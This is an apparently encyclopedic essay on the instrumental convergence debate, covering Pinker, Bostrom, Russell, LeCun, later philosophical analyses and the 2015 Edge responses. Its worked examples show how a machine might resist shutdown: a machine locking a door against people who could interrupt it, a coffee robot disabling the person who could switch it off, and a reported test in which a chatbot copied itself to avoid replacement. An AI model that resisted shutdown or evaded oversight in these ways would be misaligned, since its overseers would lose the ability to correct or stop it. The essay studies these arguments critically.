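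Bostrom concluded from this that a very intelligent machine need not care about people, and Pinker concluded that it need not care about power. They can both be right, since a machine whose only final goal is to count grains of sand doesn't care about people or power.

The disagreement is about instrumental goals, which Pinker overlooks in his essay. He gives "commandeering energy" as an example of a goal someone might program into an AI. If Bostrom is right, nobody would have to program it, because energy is useful for almost any large task. Pinker also asks why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. Omohundro had already answered this with his example of a chess robot, arguing that a safeguard may stop a machine from doing what it was built to do.

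Rob Bensinger replied to Pinker in a long footnote to the post that MIRI published in January 2015. He agreed that intelligence and final goals are independent, but denied that instrumental goals vary just as freely. Two machines whose final goals were chosen at random might have none in common and still follow many of the same policies to achieve them. He answered the remark about female lines by writing that nature is violent "not because it is male but because it is inhuman." He thought that how many people are aggressive tells us little about machines. It would be more useful to ask how often wild species treat people as friends, and how often as obstacles or food.

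Russell (2014) had made the point more briefly in *Of myths and moonshine*, which appeared two months before Pinker's essay. It was a contribution to Edge's online discussion *The Myth Of AI*, in which Pinker also took part. Russell wrote that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

In 2020, Pinker suggested that reasoning might lead a machine some of the way to morality. Anyone who wants to persuade others can't insist that only his own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This argument would count somewhat against orthogonality, but Pinker said it applies only if our interests depend on how others treat us, which would not be true of a machine that needed nothing from people.

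### A machine that only wants to finish its task

Suppose a machine values nothing except finishing a certain task. It succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will, in which case it fails. If it does nothing about the interruption, its chance of success is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The machine could prevent the interruption by locking the door. If the time this takes lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points, that chance is 0.85, so it locks the door. If the reduction is 25 points, the chance is only 0.65, so it leaves the door open. The two choices are equally good when the reduction is 18 points (0.2 × 0.9). Neither calculation includes fear, anger or ambition. Pinker is right that this machine has no lust for power, but it still shuts people out when the reduction is small enough.

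The result depends on the assumptions. With a 5% chance of interruption, leaving the door open gives 0.855, so closing it isn't worthwhile even if that loses only 5 points. The result also requires that the machine know people may interrupt it and have some way to stop them.

The most important assumption is that the machine values nothing else. The table shows the machine's expected score for each choice as its values vary, with the chance of interruption kept at 20%. A finished task is worth 1 unless the row gives another value.

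| Case | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Values only finishing; locking costs 5 points | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Values only finishing; locking costs 25 points | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Also counts shutting people out as a loss of 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Same loss, but the finished task is worth 10 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Expects people to interrupt only when finishing would do harm | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The last three rows use the 5-point penalty. In the third row, a modest dislike of shutting people out is enough to keep the door open. In the fourth, the same dislike has no effect because the task matters too much. The outcome changes once the finished task is worth more than about 2.3.

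The last row is a simple version of an approach that Russell favors, in which engineers build machines that are uncertain what people want. The machine treats an interruption as evidence that finishing would do as much harm as it normally does good. If it locks the door, it will do that harm in the 20% of cases where people would have stopped it, so its score is 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.51. It therefore prefers to let people in. Russell told Pinker that this approach has its own failure modes. For example, people's preferences can change, so the machine might try to change them.

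### Whether several goals make a machine safe

Pinker's best reply is that nobody builds machines with a single goal. He told Russell that carmakers don't design a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. They also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) calls the paperclip story and others like it "self-refuting". These stories require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it the world untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He wrote that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

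This is hard to reconcile with his own premise. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, intelligence can't give a machine a goal it lacks. Skill at balancing goals helps only with goals the machine already has. A route planner might trade off time against fuel perfectly and still send trucks past a school because nobody had told it to consider the children. Interpreting people's intentions, which Pinker also counted as part of intelligence, doesn't supply the missing goal either, since a swindler may understand exactly what his victim wants and still cheat him.

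Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring." A machine that can weigh its goals against one another has a single ranking of possible futures, no matter how many goals it has. The danger is that this ranking will differ from ours. Nobody listing human values thinks to include the color of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

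Russell is right about the logic, but Pinker's point still bears on how likely a disaster is. Each human concern that engineers manage to build into a machine rules out some disasters, as the third row of the table shows. Machines that learn from human writing may also absorb many concerns that nobody would think to list.

In the same conversation, Pinker rejected the argument that any intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to serve the colony. The phone makes no plans, so instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it. The bee is a counterexample to the claim Pinker was rejecting, that a system must maximize its own survival "at all costs". But Bostrom claims only that survival is usually a useful means to other goals, and an animal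 that gives up its life when this helps the colony fits that claim quite well.

Pinker also supported his confidence in engineers by noting that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He thought an AI that tried to seize power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without people to build its processors and supply its electricity. His advice on a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was not to build one.

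Russell doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic error, and a powerful AI would be much harder to test because the result depends on everything it might do in the world. Yet he agreed with Pinker that superintelligent AI probably won't destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer who points out what would happen if a reactor's molten sodium met the water, and thought that the culture of safety Pinker praised consists of such warnings. Pinker answered that stories about cancer experiments on the whole human race were too far-fetched to belong to ordinary engineering.

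### The coffee robot

Russell had already had much the same argument with LeCun in 2019, when LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

Russell described a robot in a toy version of a standard mathematical model of decisions. Its only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best strategy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. This corresponds to the case in the locked-door example where preventing the interruption has no downside, so any chance of interruption is reason enough to prevent it.

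LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build such machines gave them moronic objectives. He listed five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
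3. Competent engineers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong.
4. Even the most intelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine designed only to neutralize the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The first reason is correct, and it suggests giving machines short, limited tasks. The second is a prediction about engineers. The third depends on the robot letting people change its objective, but a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has as much reason to resist that as to resist being switched off. The fifth works only if engineers get the second machine's objective right after getting the first one's wrong. LeCun still thought that machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify a machine's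 objective directly, whereas societies have to rely on education and laws.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best strategy. He argued that it would risk retaliation unless the robot were all-powerful, in which case it would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's point about retaliation is a good one, and corresponds to the case where locking the door loses the machine 25 points. But that penalty shrinks as the machine becomes more capable.

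LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behavior much less than built-in ones. As evidence, he said that orangutans don't try to dominate others, even though power would help them too. But orangutans can't plan on the scale that would make such an effort worthwhile, which weakens the comparison.

Russell and LeCun both thought Facebook's history supported them. The company once designed its system to maximize clicks and later stopped. Russell took this as proof that intelligent people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun saw it as a routine correction that every new technology needs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, worried that such mistakes become more harmful as systems grow more powerful, and leave less time to react. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell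 would not. According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, nobody significantly changed their mind.

### How much convergence philosophers have found

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a more precise version of Pinker's point about conflicting goals. Thorstad argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predicting a catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't usually try to obliterate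 all their competitors.

Thorstad argues that a machine would pursue power that far only if its values were badly wrong. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that the harm no longer counted, as in the fourth row of the table. He finds no existing example that comes close. Researchers once rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head, but it was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

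The refusal is evidence that language models don't follow instructions as literally as Russell's imagined cancer machine. But GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, and its answer is only weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

Other philosophers have asked what we could predict about a machine if we knew nothing about its final goals. Suppose that four outcomes are possible and that each is equally likely to be the one the machine wants most. Letting people switch it off leads to one of them, and staying on lets it choose among the other three. The chance that it must stay on to get its favorite outcome is then 3 in 4. But suppose that one option leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between C and D. The machine is equally likely to prefer either option, so we can't predict which it will choose.

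In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a much more general version of both results. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "at least an element of truth" but may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that would let a machine bring about any outcome it liked is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals. The exception matters a great deal here because a superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to have such an option. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he is skeptical of arguments that advanced agents must.

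Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality would bias it toward leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged and making choices that give it more options later. These results partly support Bostrom, but by "bias" Gallow means only that a choice is more probable than it would be if the agent picked at random. With ten options, a probability of 11% rather than 10% would count. He still thinks such an agent would be very unlikely to take steps to eliminate others.

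These results assume random desires, which limits what they imply about real machines, since companies don't choose goals at random. Resources and continued operation are especially useful to a machine that a company has given a long and demanding task, and less useful to one it has trained to accept correction.

Some of the criticism concerns individual steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that a rational agent must try to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. A defender of Bostrom can answer that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to allow the change. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The locked-door example relies on a simple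 one, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

### Experiments on shutdown and unintended goals

In a July 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He said that it really didn't want people to shut it down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They had also supplied a company email, which said that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself. The article concludes that the chatbot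 cared about being shut down only because a human had told it to.

That isn't quite what happened. The researchers gave the model a goal about renewable energy, not about its own survival. It copied itself because that helped with the goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they had also told it to ignore everything else, and Pinker's objection is that sensible people don't do this. The test therefore supports Bostrom's reasoning about a machine with a single overriding goal, but it doesn't show how often a model with ordinary instructions would behave this way. Evidence that models' preferences are often incoherent and that their goals can drift under pressure suggests that many would not.

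The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't reason as Hinton expects machines to, since someone who goes to get coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. That is true, but people have other goals, and conquering the world would take far more effort than getting coffee the usual way. She also warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

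Other experiments count against Raza's claim that a machine without an evolutionary history can have only the purposes its makers choose. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees in places full of them. In new surroundings, it kept chopping as fast as it could and caused deforestation. The researchers intended neither result, and neither agent was a product of natural selection. Collecting keys is very different from seeking power, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. But if training can give a machine goals that nobody intended, Raza was wrong to assume that engineers can simply choose them.

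## The Edge question of 2015 as a sample of opinion

Pinker, Raza, Bach and Dennett were all answering the 2015 Edge question, "What do you think about machines that think?" Each year the literary agent John Brockman, who published the website Edge, sent one question to scientists, writers and artists and posted their short replies. The 2015 replies are good evidence of which arguments came readily to prominent intellectuals when asked about the subject, but poor evidence of how common any view was among philosophers.

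### Brockman's prompt and the 192 contributors

In his introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that old debates about whether computers "really" think had led to new ones about how to deal with them. He mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence, the astronomer Martin Rees's phrase "Our Final Hour" and Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. He also asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights. Given these three warnings of disaster, many contributors probably felt he was asking whether they agreed with Hawking.

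Brockman told contributors to leave out science fiction and the movies, but several brought them up anyway. The software designer Kai Krause wrote that Hollywood ought to be ashamed of itself, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind blamed it for the doomsday images in the press. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people feel a "bizarre" need to discuss films whenever machine intelligence comes up, and that they fit any complex new idea into a familiar cliché.

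Reports of the number of answers vary. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gave 182, a notice of the German edition gave 175, and The Marginalian (2015) gave 192. Edge announced 186 responses but listed 192 contributors. Both figures are consistent with its list of 187 entries. Three entries have two authors and one has three, which makes 192 people. One entry is a picture by the artist Katinka Matson, a co-founder of Edge, and without it there are 186 entries.

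Omohundro (2015) noted in *Edge Essay* that the contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting their own. The essays came out later that year as a 541-page book, *What to Think About Machines That Think* (Brockman, 2015).

### What a sample of this kind can show

Because the contributors wrote separately, an argument that many of them made is probably one that many educated people found natural. But they were not fully independent, since two months earlier Edge had hosted its discussion of "The Myth of AI", in which Pinker, Brooks, Krause and Russell took part. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, considered the arguments in that discussion broadly representative of those it had seen against worrying about AI.

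Brockman also chose whom to ask, and some of them were his own clients, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed when she wrote about the question. Edge describes ten of the 192 contributors as philosophers or as working in philosophy, and counting Bostrom there are eleven. Searle, Chalmers, Floridi, Boden and Bringsjord are not on the list. Brockman did not pick the eleven at random, but even a random group of that size would have about a 9% chance of missing a view held by a fifth of the profession (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086).

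The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a useful partial guide, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). It contains excerpts about the motives of AI and the likely outcomes from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. MIRI sorted the writers by profession but did not tally their opinions. Four of the 32 had ties to MIRI.

### Gelernter's french fries

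The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter argued in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* (2015) that computers will never think. He reasoned that a computer produces only information, so it can't put a potato into the state of being french fried. In his view, happiness is also a physical state of a particular object, a person, so a computer can't produce that either. He thought a mind needs a whole spectrum, from concentrated thinking to pure feeling, so a machine without feeling could imitate parts of thinking but would have no mind.

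Gelernter's comparison with potatoes is close to Searle's point that a computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, and it has the same weakness. The output of a program isn't happiness, but a running computer is also a physical object that changes state in response to its surroundings, much as the litmus paper in Gelernter's example does. The comparison doesn't settle whether any of those states could be a feeling.

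Gelernter drew no conclusion about danger, and one of his concessions would make it hard to draw a reassuring one. He granted that computers can make other machines act on physical things, but he credited the results to those machines: "Robots can fly but computers can't." By that accounting, a computer that controls a kitchen robot never fries a potato itself, but the robot could still burn down the restaurant while under the computer's control.

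Other contributors also distinguished human thinking from what machines do. The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo imagined a hiker who meets a mountain lion, thinks "I'm going to die" and feels afraid. They cited recent work suggesting that the thought and the fear belong to a single process, and saw no good evidence that machines process information this way. They denied only that computers think as we do, not that computers can think. Noga Arikha of the Warburg Institute made a similar argument based on the body. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, doubted that anyone will ever replicate an "embodied emotional being", and expected machines to go on evolving "according to our needs".

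The biologist Tecumseh Fitch (2015) argued in *Nano-Intentionality* that we have little to fear because silicon computers can't change their detailed material form in response to events, and so can't change their future computations that way. But a learning program does change its future computations by altering stored numbers, as Häggström's self-tuning chess program did without new hardware.

Roger Schank, whose story-reading programs Searle had attacked in 1980, made an argument rather like Searle's. He wrote that nothing we can produce should frighten anyone. A household robot would not form a union with other robots, because servants are annoying only when they are people with human needs, and computers have none. Schank was right that robots would not form unions for that reason, but the danger Bostrom described doesn't depend on machines having needs. The engineer Bart Kosko argued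 that learning algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications, so they were unlikely to "wake up one day and take over the world". This is a weak argument, because a description of the brain's chemistry wouldn't suggest that people have ambitions either.

### Metzinger on machines that suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked almost the reverse of Brockman's implied question. He was concerned about what people might do to machines. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, proposed that human thinking is so efficient because we suffer so much, since fragile bodies and the fear of death keep us striving. He then set out four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

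1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a pain as its own.
3. Some of its states have a negative value, and it experiences them as the frustration of its own preferences.
4. Those states are "transparent", which means that they seem undeniably real to the system, so that it can't distance itself from them.

A system that fails any one of these four conditions can't suffer, which rules out unconscious robots and conscious robots with no sense of self. Metzinger thought meeting all four might be enough for suffering, though he did not claim that it is. He therefore held that we should treat any system that meets them all as an object of ethical concern, and he was "strictly against" even risking the creation of one.

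Metzinger's essay does not change the case for risk, but it bears on Boden's later claim that real goals require needs. If she was right, and if a highly capable planner must also have something to lose, then engineers could build such a planner only by making a machine that might suffer. Metzinger left open whether intelligence can exist without this "existential concern".

### Brooks on performance and competence

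Rodney Brooks had already argued in 2014 that an AI capable of malevolence was probably centuries away. In his Edge essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), he explained the mistake he thought people worried about AI were making. He began with "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's term for words, such as "think", that carry many meanings. When a person does one thing well, we can usually infer that she can do a range of related things. Brooks argued that we wrongly make the same inference about machines.

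His main example was a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can label the photograph this way also knows where the baby is and how its parts fit together. The program could only assign each pixel a probability of belonging to the baby. It might have applied the same label to a collage of feet and eyes, and it would have been useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up or change its diaper. Similarly, chess programs beat everyone but couldn't explain a move in terms that would help a student.

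Brooks's essay is the best short account in the collection of why one impressive demonstration proves little, but it is less successful as a reason for calm. Brooks recalled that researchers were wrongly sure for years that backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning, had no future. He said that nobody knew how long the remaining work would take or whether it would reach a dead end. This supports uncertainty, yet he concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded" and compared them to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drive.

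Whether a program could threaten humanity also depends on how many tasks it does well. Excelling at one task would not make it a threat, but excelling at programming, persuasion, planning and engineering might, even if it lacked the understanding that lets a person teach those skills.

Other contributors were blunter. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in a three-sentence reply that he didn't believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. The journalist Rolf Dobelli called his essay "Self-Aware AI? Not in 1,000 Years!" The psychologist Gary Marcus was more moderate. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015), he saw no limit in principle ("carbon isn't magical") but thought the hype was far ahead of reality. Gershenfeld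 (2015), in *Yes, But*, expected growth in AI to level off and the extreme hopes and fears to fade as it did.

The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre thought general-purpose AI nearly as unlikely in the near future, but drew the opposite conclusion. He gave it about a 1% chance within ten years and 10% within thirty. He argued that evolution had tested human minds for stability over a very long time, whereas researchers would cobble the first general AIs together from parts that barely worked together. He therefore thought such an AI would quite likely be insane. He was frustrated by people who said they expected one outcome and so weren't worried about another. With stakes this high, he wrote, even 99% confidence is not enough, and physicists would never have built the Large Hadron Collider if it had carried a 1% chance of producing a black hole that consumed the world.

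DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also denied that human-level AI was imminent. They thought researchers would have time to work on safety before it arrived.

### Norvig on intelligence as a "monolithic superpower"

Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, had written the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell. He was the skeptic who engaged most directly with the technical worry. Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, accepted that nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely and reliably, but added that nobody knows how to build other large systems safely either. His example was the internal combustion engine, which has served people well but has also brought pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year.

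Norvig also accepted that a machine that maximizes expected utility will do the wrong thing if people describe their desires wrongly, but he considered this an old problem. The framers of the US Constitution made what we now recognize as an error in specifying what the country wanted, and over 600,000 people died in correcting it through the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

That example seems to support the other side. It shows that clever people can misstate a very important goal, and that a system built on the mistake may resist correction. Americans could correct the mistake because the side that wanted the change was strong enough to win a war, whereas Bostrom worries about a mistake in a system that nobody is strong enough to correct.

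Norvig's own contribution attacked Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which he said "fetishizes" intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He argued that the smartest person isn't always the most successful, and that governments don't always adopt the wisest policies. He had recently spent an hour reading about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a machine as clever as a person and a thousand times as fast would not have found one either. He added that some problems are so hard to compute that no amount of cleverness will help.

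This challenges premise 1 of the case for risk, about how much power a superintelligence would have. Norvig's skepticism about speed is reasonable. In the hour of his example, the fast machine would do a thousand hours of thinking, or about half a year of full-time work, and diplomats have spent far longer on the problem. But peace is an unusually hard test, because a solution has to satisfy people who want incompatible things. A machine pursuing only its own goals would not need their agreement. And, as with McDermott's puzzles, a problem that no possible mind could solve gives people no advantage over a machine.

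The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity. He described it as a set of solutions to independent problems, and concluded that there is little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine. If he was right, machines will pass people in one ability after another. That makes a surprise less likely, but a machine could still end up ahead in all of them.

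Norvig worried most that autonomous systems might displace workers within years, whereas earlier revolutions had taken generations. Others also named a more pressing danger. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan thought we may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but must first worry about giving machines decisions that they lack the intelligence to make. Their view is very close to Dennett's. Krause feared the use of AI by insurers, drug companies and the military. Harari (2015), in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, doubted that the fear of a world controlled by machines was valid, and was more concerned about people who think like machines.

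### Clark on machines that learn from us

In *You Are What You Eat*, Andy Clark (2015) gave a reason for calm that no other skeptic in this debate had developed. He suspected that the more machines learned, the more human their thinking would become. Other writers on AI often assumed that learning machines would be alien, with goals we couldn't fathom. Clark argued that to become generally intelligent, a machine has to learn about the world in general, and the largest available store of such facts is what people leave online. A machine trained on our words and pictures would almost have to form concepts much like ours. It might even learn to apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as we do, without a human body, though he called the claim "possibly outrageous".

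Clark's prediction turned out to be a good forecast of how companies would build their most capable systems. Large language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and they handle human concepts, including moral ones, far better than most people expected in 2015. Thorstad reported that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors for the sake of a cancer cure, which is the kind of answer Clark would have predicted.

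Clark's argument, though, was about how machines would understand the world, which doesn't settle whether they would share our motives. A historian can learn to apply the word "heresy" exactly as an inquisitor did without wanting to punish heretics. Clark raised the question of motivation himself, but his only answer was that our feelings have also left traces in the data. Human motives are not always reassuring either, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay showed. Clark allowed that machines might still turn on us, but he expected them to do so in "all-too-familiar" ways, which he hoped we could avoid by giving them due respect and freedom.

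His argument gives a reason to expect some overlap between a machine's goals and ours. This weakens the third premise of the case for risk but does not change the probability of the orthogonality thesis.

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, came much closer to denying orthogonality. He claimed that all intelligent machines will try to keep their options open. He argued that destructive acts are "highly unintelligent" because they are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. But some irreversible acts increase the freedom of whoever performs them. For example, a prisoner who gets out of his cell and destroys its only key has more options than before. Wissner-Gross still recommended, for safety, that engineers consider building machines that maximize humanity's freedom instead of their own.

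Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems at ETH Zurich, expected machines to learn that cooperation is beneficial, and thought it might be better to let them evolve their own "superior ethics" than to give them ours. But agents benefit most from cooperation when they need one another, and a superintelligence might not need us.

### The contributors who expected serious danger

Bostrom used his essay mostly to ask for more research. He wrote that there is little information about when superintelligence will arrive, so we should spread our estimates over a wide range of dates. He allowed that the problem of controlling it might have an easy solution, or that things might work out without special effort. He wanted talented people to enter the field early, so that they would be in place when the challenge became clearer.

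Russell criticized his fellow AI researchers for treating the objective as given from outside, as economists and statisticians do. They don't blame a machine that makes excellent decisions in pursuit of a bad objective, but Russell remarked that people would blame him if he behaved that way. We expect a person to learn what is desirable as well as what is true, and Russell wanted research on machines that do both.

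Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for orthogonality by imagining a mind that prefers a galaxy full of happy and varied creatures to a galaxy of paperclips. Some step in that mind compares the two and ranks the first higher. A slightly different mind could have the same beliefs about the world but reverse that ranking, and it would pursue paperclips. The argument doesn't show which of the two minds engineers are likely to build, but to answer it, Wissner-Gross would have to explain why reversing one comparison makes a mind worse at planning.

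Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compared AI with genetic engineering, where sober analysis had led to safety protocols. He thought the case was harder to make for AI because people have poor intuitions about nonhuman minds.

### Thirty answers sorted by argument

The table sorts thirty of the 187 entries, most of them written by philosophers and computer scientists. Each entry appears once, under the main reason its writer gave for calm or concern. If the writer didn't discuss danger, the entry appears under the writer's main claim about machines. Writers who expected serious harm from superintelligence are all in the last row, whatever else they argued, so Bach and Pinker are in different rows.

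| Main argument | Writers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do not think, feel or want as people do | Arikha, Fitch, Gelernter, Gruber and Saucedo, Kosko, Schank | 6 |
| Superintelligence is far off or will not come suddenly | Brooks, Dobelli, Freeman Dyson, Gershenfeld, Marcus, Poggio | 6 |
| Other dangers are greater | Dennett, Harari, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Krause, Norvig | 5 |
| A wish for power does not come with intelligence | Pinker, Raza | 2 |
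| Machines will acquire humanlike or better values | Clark, Helbing, Wissner-Gross | 3 |
| Superintelligence is a serious risk | Aguirre, Bach, Bostrom, Hillis, Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | 8 |

Another reader could reasonably classify several of these entries differently. Norvig's remarks on intelligence, for example, matter more to the case for risk than his remarks on jobs. The proportions don't describe the other 157 entries. Half of the writers in the last row had ties to MIRI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be.

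### Who mentioned instrumental goals

Omohundro's answer, *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015), restates in a few lines his 2008 argument that most goals give a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

Ten of the 22 skeptical essays don't mention this argument: those by Arikha, Brooks, Clark, Dennett, Dyson, Gelernter, Gruber and Saucedo, Norvig, Pinker, and Raza. Of these, Pinker came closest to it when he asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. Wissner-Gross is the clearest exception among the skeptics, since his claim that every intelligent machine will seek freedom of action is a kind of instrumental convergence.

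Even some people who worried about machines overlooked Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. The security expert Bruce Schneier feared that the law could not deter a machine from crime. He wrote that threatening it with execution would have no effect unless someone had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. If Omohundro is right, any capable machine with an unfinished task would have some reason to take the threat seriously.

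The omission has innocent explanations. Brockman wanted short answers, and Bostrom's book was only six months old. Bostrom himself didn't spell out either of his theses for Edge and referred readers to what he had written elsewhere. He thought that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of the recent work, and the ten essays are consistent with that.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose essay fits none of the rows, did offer a reply. He thought an intelligence explosion would become dangerous only when a system could give its own creations autonomy and resources, so people should limit those resources. To the objection that a devious system might persuade people to give it more, he answered that engineers easily limit the resources of new devices every day. They do, but most of those devices can't try to persuade anyone, and their owners wouldn't profit from lifting the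 limits.
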